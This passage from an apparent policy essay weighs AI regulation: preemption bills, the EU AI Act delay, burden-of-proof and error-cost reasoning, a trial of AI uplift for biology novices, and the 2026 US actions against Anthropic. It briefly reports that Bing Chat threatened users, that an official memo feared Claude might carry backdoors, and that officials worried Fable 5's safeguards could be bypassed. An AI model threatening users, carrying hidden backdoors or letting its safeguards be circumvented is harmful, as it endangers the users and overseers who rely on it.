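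This would be a large increase in federal power over AI developers, but a company's total duties could still fall in some respects. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation, the bill would cover fewer of those models, and the states could not fill the gap with rules of the same kind. Lori Trahan's November rewrite, which would let more protective state laws stand, largely solves this problem. It would also weaken the bill's appeal to anyone who supported it to get rid of the patchwork of state laws. The sponsors had promised developers "a single, clear national standard" in her office's announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

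The bill has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December.

Senators are working on their own version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators want developers to have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not released a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

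Cruz, one of the negotiators, argued against "European-style regulations" in 2025. A power to block a model's release is stricter than anything in SB 53, so his support for preemption is now weak evidence of how many duties he thinks developers should have. Whether such a bill deregulates in the long run depends partly on whether states can act again if the federal duties prove inadequate.

### The European Union's delay

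The EU has weakened its rules in a different way, by postponing them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses people for credit, include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

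The Commission's reasons for the delay were mostly about cost. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and a company that has to guess what a law requires may spend a lot of money and still guess wrong. The Commission had also been under pressure over Europe's competitiveness. Abiri notes that before proposing the delay, it had asked for ideas on how to reduce the Act's burden on smaller companies. He doubts that such rules explain much of Europe's lag in technology, and cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who puts more of the blame on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy.

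The argument from competition explains the delay less well. The EU largely kept its duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, but it would have relaxed them if it had mainly wanted to catch up in frontier AI. The postponed duties concern ordinary harms such as unfair rejection for a job, and a Chinese lead in frontier AI would neither prevent nor excuse those harms. The May agreement even added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

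A delay is easier to defend than a repeal because the duties eventually take effect. But when they do, they won't help job applicants who suffered discrimination in the meantime. The Commission first suggested that the duties start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The negotiators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. If the standards are late again, companies could make the same argument for another delay in 2027.

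## Scientific uncertainty and the burden of proof

The EU could blame its delay on late technical standards. The gap is larger for frontier AI, because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the risk of a catastrophe or on which precautions would reduce it. On 7 August 2024, two letters about California's SB 1047 drew opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) accepted that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, but concluded that developers should test their models and take precautions now.

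Lofgren and the professors disagreed somewhat about how likely a catastrophe was. They also disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof and how bad it would be to be wrong.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution loses. If regulators carry the burden in AI policy, a company may release a model until they show that it is dangerous. If developers carry it, they must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. The claim that "the science is immature" therefore supports either policy only when combined with a premise about what should happen by default.

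The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version only rules out demanding certainty before acting. The strong version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is harmless.

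Nobody could satisfy the strong version of the precautionary principle for a frontier model, because no test can show that a model will never help an attacker. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that this version also forbids the precautions themselves. For example, nobody can prove that blocking a model won't delay a cure for a disease. Waiting for proof of harm before regulating has a similar defect, because conclusive proof that a model can cause a catastrophe may come only after it has caused one.

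Developers have sometimes accepted part of the burden of proof. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Such announcements may also serve a commercial purpose, but the companies acted on a risk they couldn't rule out, which is a much easier test to meet than showing that the harm happens.

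### What an error costs

Decision theory replaces the all-or-nothing burden with a probability. Suppose that a harm will occur with probability *p* unless the government acts. If the government acts and the harm was never coming, society bears a cost *C*, such as lost innovation. If the government does nothing and the harm comes, society bears a cost *L*, which is the damage that acting would have prevented minus what acting would have cost. Acting is better on average when

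*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The government should act when the probability of harm exceeds the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act. If failing to act would cause 99 times the loss of acting wrongly, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If it would cause four times the loss, the threshold is 20%. At a probability of 5%, the government should therefore act in the first case and leave the technology alone in the second.

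MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* explains the legal scholar John Kaplan's 1968 argument that courts should base verdicts on both the probability of guilt and the harm of each possible error. For example, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) discusses a case closer to AI regulation, in which a court restrains someone for a crime they might commit later. Some authors would use the same kind of calculation to set the standard of proof for such restraint.

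The thresholds of 1% and 20% assume that the government's measure prevents all of the harm, which few AI rules would do. Suppose that a rule costs 1 unit whatever happens and that the harm would do 100 units of damage. Preventing all of it saves 99 units after the cost of the rule, which is the 1-to-99 case. Preventing half of it saves only 49, so the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. In general, one divides the original threshold by the share of the harm that the rule prevents:

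| Share of the harm prevented | Threshold, costs of 1 to 99 | Threshold, costs of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 20% |
| Half | 2% | 40% |
| A fifth | 5% | 100% |

In the bottom right corner, the rule breaks even only if the harm is certain, so a rule that prevented any less would not be worth having.

A weak rule can be easier to justify than a strong one if it costs much less. A reporting duty that costs 0.01 units and prevents 5% of a 100-unit harm is worth its cost if the probability of that harm is above 0.01/5, or 0.2%.

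The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*, the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating it is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. A government still can't avoid the question, it seems, since by doing nothing it acts as if *p* were below the threshold. But that doesn't establish what *p* is. If serious estimates run from 0.01% to 20%, people can pick the one that suits the policy they already wanted.

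The formula also leaves out the option of deciding later. A government could often wait a year and learn something. Waiting makes sense if the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does and could change the decision.

### Values inside the science

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner denied that scientists can supply the probabilities and leave politicians to weigh the consequences. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

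Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do, because reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. His argument is not quite decisive, since a scientist could publish a wide range of probabilities and explain where it came from.

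Douglas (2000) points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make many choices before they reach a final probability, including which method to use, which data to trust and how to interpret them. Politicians never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences of getting them wrong.

Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare exposed animals with unexposed ones and call a difference significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. A stricter standard for significance gives fewer false positives (harmless chemicals that look dangerous) but more false negatives (dangerous chemicals that look harmless). Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

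On this account, values help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence themselves. A company's hope that its model is safe is no reason to believe that it is. People who test AI models must repeatedly decide how much evidence is enough. They choose how many attempts the model gets at a dangerous task, whether to switch off its safeguards first, and what score counts as alarming. An official who then announces that tests found "no significant risk" is reporting both the result and the testers' view of which mistakes matter more.

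This doesn't make the result arbitrary. Legislators could tell testers which kind of error worries them more, and testers could show whether their conclusion would hold under a stricter or looser standard.

### Evidence-based policy and its critics

Casper and his co-authors joke that "evidence-based policy" is hard to oppose. They wrote partly in reply to a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. That article argued that evidence of AI's risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Bommasani's group wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

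Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about the openly offensive statements a model makes than about its subtler prejudices. A record of success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

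They add that the law can reduce how much evidence exists, because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers in case the documents turn up in court. A government that waits for evidence before it requires companies to document anything may therefore wait a long time.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

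The error-cost rule mostly supports Casper and colleagues, because process rules are cheap and produce information that improves later decisions. But they go too far in calling the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". Complying with fifteen duties costs more than complying with one, and forms produce very little evidence if officials can't interpret them. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and complain about an article in which five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. Such affiliations are a good reason to check the article's arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

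The two sides disagreed less by July 2025, when Bommasani and a larger group published a new version of their case. They listed several authors' industry ties and acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had exploited uncertainty. They called for policy to speed up the production of evidence through testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. Both sides therefore want governments to act now to learn more, and to have stronger evidence before taking the most restrictive measures.

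They still disagree about proxies such as training computation. Bommasani's group warns against relying on them entirely, but Casper and colleagues defend training computation as perhaps the only workable test until governments can evaluate models well. The two groups disagree more about what to do while the evidence remains poor. Bommasani's group would measure marginal risk and strengthen defences that are useful in any case, such as software security. Casper and colleagues worry more that people who benefit from delay will never find the evidence sufficient.

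### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt plans for preventing catastrophes, submit to audits and be able to shut the models down. In some cases, the attorney general could have sued before any harm occurred. But the bill didn't require a licence, and it let companies assess their own risks.

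Lofgren objected that the bill tied liability to guidance and standards that did not exist yet, so a developer couldn't know whether it had done enough. She also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Her first objection counts against the bill even if the danger is real, while the strength of her second depends on how much evidence one should expect before a new kind of disaster.

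NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of industry groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet misused a model to cause mass deaths. That is true, but it is weak evidence against the risk. If the chance of such an attack were 5% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of two years passing without one. Someone who initially thought a 5% annual risk and no risk were equally likely should still put the probability of the first at about 47% after two years without an attack.

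The professors also overreached when they wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. A company pays for audits and legal advice even if the catastrophe never comes. Their argument leaves out those payments, which are part of the cost of regulating a risk that isn't real.

Anthropic (2024) took a position between the two in a letter of 21 August, which Amodei signed. After getting many of the amendments it had asked for, the company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It expected that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. It argued that the science was still young, which was a reason both to avoid writing detailed rules too early and to push companies to develop the science.

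Anthropic proposed dealing with this uncertainty through regulation that adapts. A law could first require companies to have a safety plan and be honest about it, without dictating its contents. Detailed rules could follow once people knew what worked, perhaps in two or three years. Mistakes would do less harm under this approach because officials commit themselves to less. But it also leaves much of the judgement to the companies. Anthropic admitted that disclosure alone might let them declare very weak plans, so it also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

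Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but he insisted that any California law be "based on empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom was calling the risks urgent while asking everyone to move cautiously.

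Newsom's position is more consistent than Wiener allowed. Someone can think the state should act before a disaster and also want evidence that a particular measure targets the right models. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". In terms of the error-cost rule, he was questioning how much of the harm the bill would prevent.

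But the complaint doesn't clearly support a veto. A law that covers only the largest models may still be worth having if those models pose much of the risk, and legislators can extend it later. Newsom also didn't say what evidence would have satisfied him. A demand for scientific evidence without a stated standard can postpone a decision indefinitely, even if it is made in good faith.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom worked with a group of academics on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which came out in June 2025. He signed SB 53 three months later. SB 53 asked much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so it required less evidence to justify. California went about a year without either law, and no AI catastrophe occurred in that time. That doesn't prove that the veto was right, because a risk can be real even when the harm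 doesn't occur.

### A trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are among the harms that legislators cite most often, and researchers have run an unusually good experiment on this risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

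The participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the methods. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

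So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. In a later analysis, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI hinders people somewhat) to 2.62 (AI helps a lot).

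The results for growing cells illustrate inductive risk. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 5.9%, just over the customary limit of 5%, so the result doesn't count as statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was 80% to 63%, and the probability was 2.5%. A researcher who feared missing a danger more than raising a false alarm could reasonably have chosen a limit of 10%, which would have made the full-group result significant.

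The trial did not prove that the models are dangerous, but it also did not rule out that they more than doubled the success rate. People who think regulators must prove danger and people who think developers must prove safety can therefore both cite it accurately in support of their positions.

Opponents of regulation may fairly infer that mid-2025 models didn't give novices the skills of a virologist. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". They can also infer that written tests exaggerate the danger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but only on computer-based tasks. Opponents can't infer that models are safe, or that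 AI gives little help to trained biologists, whom the trial didn't study.

Supporters of regulation can point to signs in the trial that AI helped modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But they can't cite the trial as proof that AI enables novices to make a virus, and they should lower their estimate of the danger from models of that generation.

The models have advanced a great deal since then, which favours the supporters. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right DNA pieces but only 12 of them then managed the assembly, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and method, and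 that the others had often gone wrong because a model gave them bad advice. The success rate at the hands-on step might therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. A repeat of the trial would probably find that models help more than they did in the original, but how much more is uncertain because better advice doesn't improve people's manual skill.

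A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute provides some probabilities for the error-cost rule. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they knew them. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a median of 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, which suggests that expertise in viruses doesn't make someone good at predicting what novices can do with a chatbot.

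The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the chance at 0.7%.

All these figures are below the 1% threshold in the earlier example, but a rule could still be justified, because the threshold depends on the costs. A 0.2% annual chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. A rule that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth up to $200 million a year. If the chance were 0.7%, the rule would be worth up to $700 million a year. An AI rule might well prevent less than a tenth, since many such outbreaks would not involve AI.

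Better evidence costs little compared with those sums. METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. Time is the greater difficulty, because the work took four people over a year. The participants used models from the summer of 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the explanation of what went wrong followed in November. Unless researchers can work faster, which METR considers possible, a legislature that waits for a trial of each generation of models will make decisions about models that developers have already replaced.

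## National security claims and executive discretion

A legislature may have to wait a year for good evidence about a new model, but a president or minister who cites national security can act within hours, often without showing anyone the evidence. The US government did this to Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department put export controls on its two most advanced models.

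### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that someone turns an issue into a matter of security by talking about it in a particular way, which they called securitisation. Suppose a minister tells parliament that a hostile state will soon use AI to shut down the power grid, and that the country might not survive. She asks for the power to seize data centres without going to court. The minister is the speaker, and the country is the threatened object. She claims the threat is existential, so nothing else will matter unless the country deals with it first. Parliament is the audience that has to accept this claim. Seizing data centres without court approval is the exceptional measure, which normal politics wouldn't allow.

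The minister's speech is only a securitising move. Securitisation succeeds if parliament accepts the threat as a reason to set aside the usual rules, and fails if members send the proposal to a committee and never act on it. In an example from *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025), American officials describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but the outcome is still uncertain because European companies may trust their own good experience with the hardware more than the warning.

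The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, since a minister can securitise a genuine danger. It is harder to apply where a law already gives officials emergency powers, because they may not need to persuade anyone before using them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde recognised that securitisation can become institutionalised in this way, especially in military matters.

Securitisation appeals to emergency, while technocratic legitimation appeals to expertise. Officials can make either appeal alone, but secret expertise lets them make both. An official who says that classified tests show a model to be dangerous relies on the testers' authority and also has an excuse for not publishing the results, so outsiders can't check how good the tests are. The June 2026 order, for example, relies on a classified benchmark.

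People use security claims to argue for both more and less regulation. In December 2025, Trump cited the race with foreign adversaries as a reason to get rid of state AI laws. Six months later, his commerce secretary cited national security in restricting a company's products. According to *License To Model*, a law firm's account in Mondaq, the government wants to use AI without restrictions while limiting foreigners' access to the best models. These positions are fairly consistent if the goal is national power, but a developer can't tell from a security claim alone whether to expect more duties or fewer.

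### Comparing the words of three governments

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, assume that the EU, the United States and China have all securitised AI, and ask why the three still regulate it so differently. Their corpus consists of official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, though the paper doesn't list every document.

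A program moved through each set of texts, looking at a window of 15 terms at a time, and recorded which terms appeared together. Guo and Zhang then scored each pair by how much more often the two terms met than chance would predict:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] / −log₂ *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. For example, if two terms each appear in 10% of windows and both appear in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

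Guo and Zhang used these scores to draw a network of linked terms for each government. A term's degree centrality is the share of other terms it links to. Its eigenvector centrality is higher if those terms are also well connected. They treat degree centrality as a sign of what a government sees as the problem, and eigenvector centrality as a sign of how it exercises power.

| | EU | United States | China |
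|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generation/synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest associate of "safety" (NPMI) | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must keep society stable. Governments that sign a joint statement on "AI safety" may therefore be agreeing to different things.

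This is plausible, but there is very little American evidence for it. "Robustness", the closest associate of "safety" in the US texts, appears in only 15 windows by the paper's count. The window moves one term at a time, so a single use of a word falls in 15 windows, and the score for "robustness" therefore comes from one use. "Finance" scored 0.401 for eigenvector centrality although the US texts use it only six times. Lists probably explain some of these scores, because words like "education", "employment" and "finance" gain links to each other whenever a document lists them together. The EU result is much better supported, since "health" appears 83 times.

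Counting which words appear together also can't distinguish a claim from its denial. It can't show whether a speaker described AI as a threat to survival, whether an audience agreed, or whether officials then took exceptional measures. The study therefore doesn't test whether any of the three governments securitised AI. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement. The American texts they studied suggested that the government leaves AI to markets and sector regulators, and few readers would have predicted from them what it did to Anthropic in 2026.

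### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

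In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a government wouldn't want to force a company it suspected of sabotage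 to supply it with software. They don't quite contradict each other, though, since a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump wrote on social media that the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

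Most parts of a securitising move are easy to identify here. Trump and Hegseth were the speakers, the troops and national security were the threatened objects, and the ban was the exceptional measure. The audience is harder to identify because the federal agencies, which began cutting off access the same day, had to follow the president's orders whether or not he had persuaded them.

Trump and Hegseth first appealed to emergency, and the appeal to technical expertise came after the announcement. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press.

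The government's technical argument did badly in court. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

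### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Lin issued an early ruling for the company on 26 March, but that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the designation in April.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, rejected the designation under the first law. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record described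 any alternative the Pentagon had considered. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority took the view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

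The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the first law requires hostile intent and the second, as the majority read it, does not. But the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. There was some evidence for each finding. Michael's memo listed the company's behaviour in the press among his reasons, but the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy, and Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract terms. The courts also disagreed about whether the matter was urgent enough for the government to act before hearing from the company.

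Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces contract terms officials dislike, even if the terms are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith. National Law Review points out that this reading might even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. A definition this broad could fit almost any software supplier, so in practice officials would decide whom to exclude.

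The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use, on 9 June 2026. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that two days later Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, told the White House that users might be able to get around those safeguards. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei told them the problem was narrow.

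On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown write in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that Lutnick cited two provisions as the legal basis. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

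Both uses were new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. The lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

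The government's reasons are less clear than its legal basis. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Officials then anonymously gave reporters several explanations. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable. Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said they never raised this suspicion with the company.

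These reasons call for different responses. If the safeguards were faulty, Anthropic needed to repair them, and American users were as much a concern as foreign ones. If a Chinese group had broken in, it made sense to restrict access from abroad, but not to stop Canadian and British employees from working. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters the order was "not well thought-out". Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* notes that even some supporters of export controls on AI were puzzled.

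Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the controls did little to protect anyone. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

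Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos controls on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Less than a month earlier, Trump had signed an order that expressly ruled out licensing for new models. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

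Securitisation theory fits the export controls less well than it fits the Pentagon's designation. Before acting, officials tried to persuade one company in private, but they didn't try to persuade the public of a threat. When the company wasn't persuaded, they used powers Congress had already given them.

### Speed, secrecy and dependence

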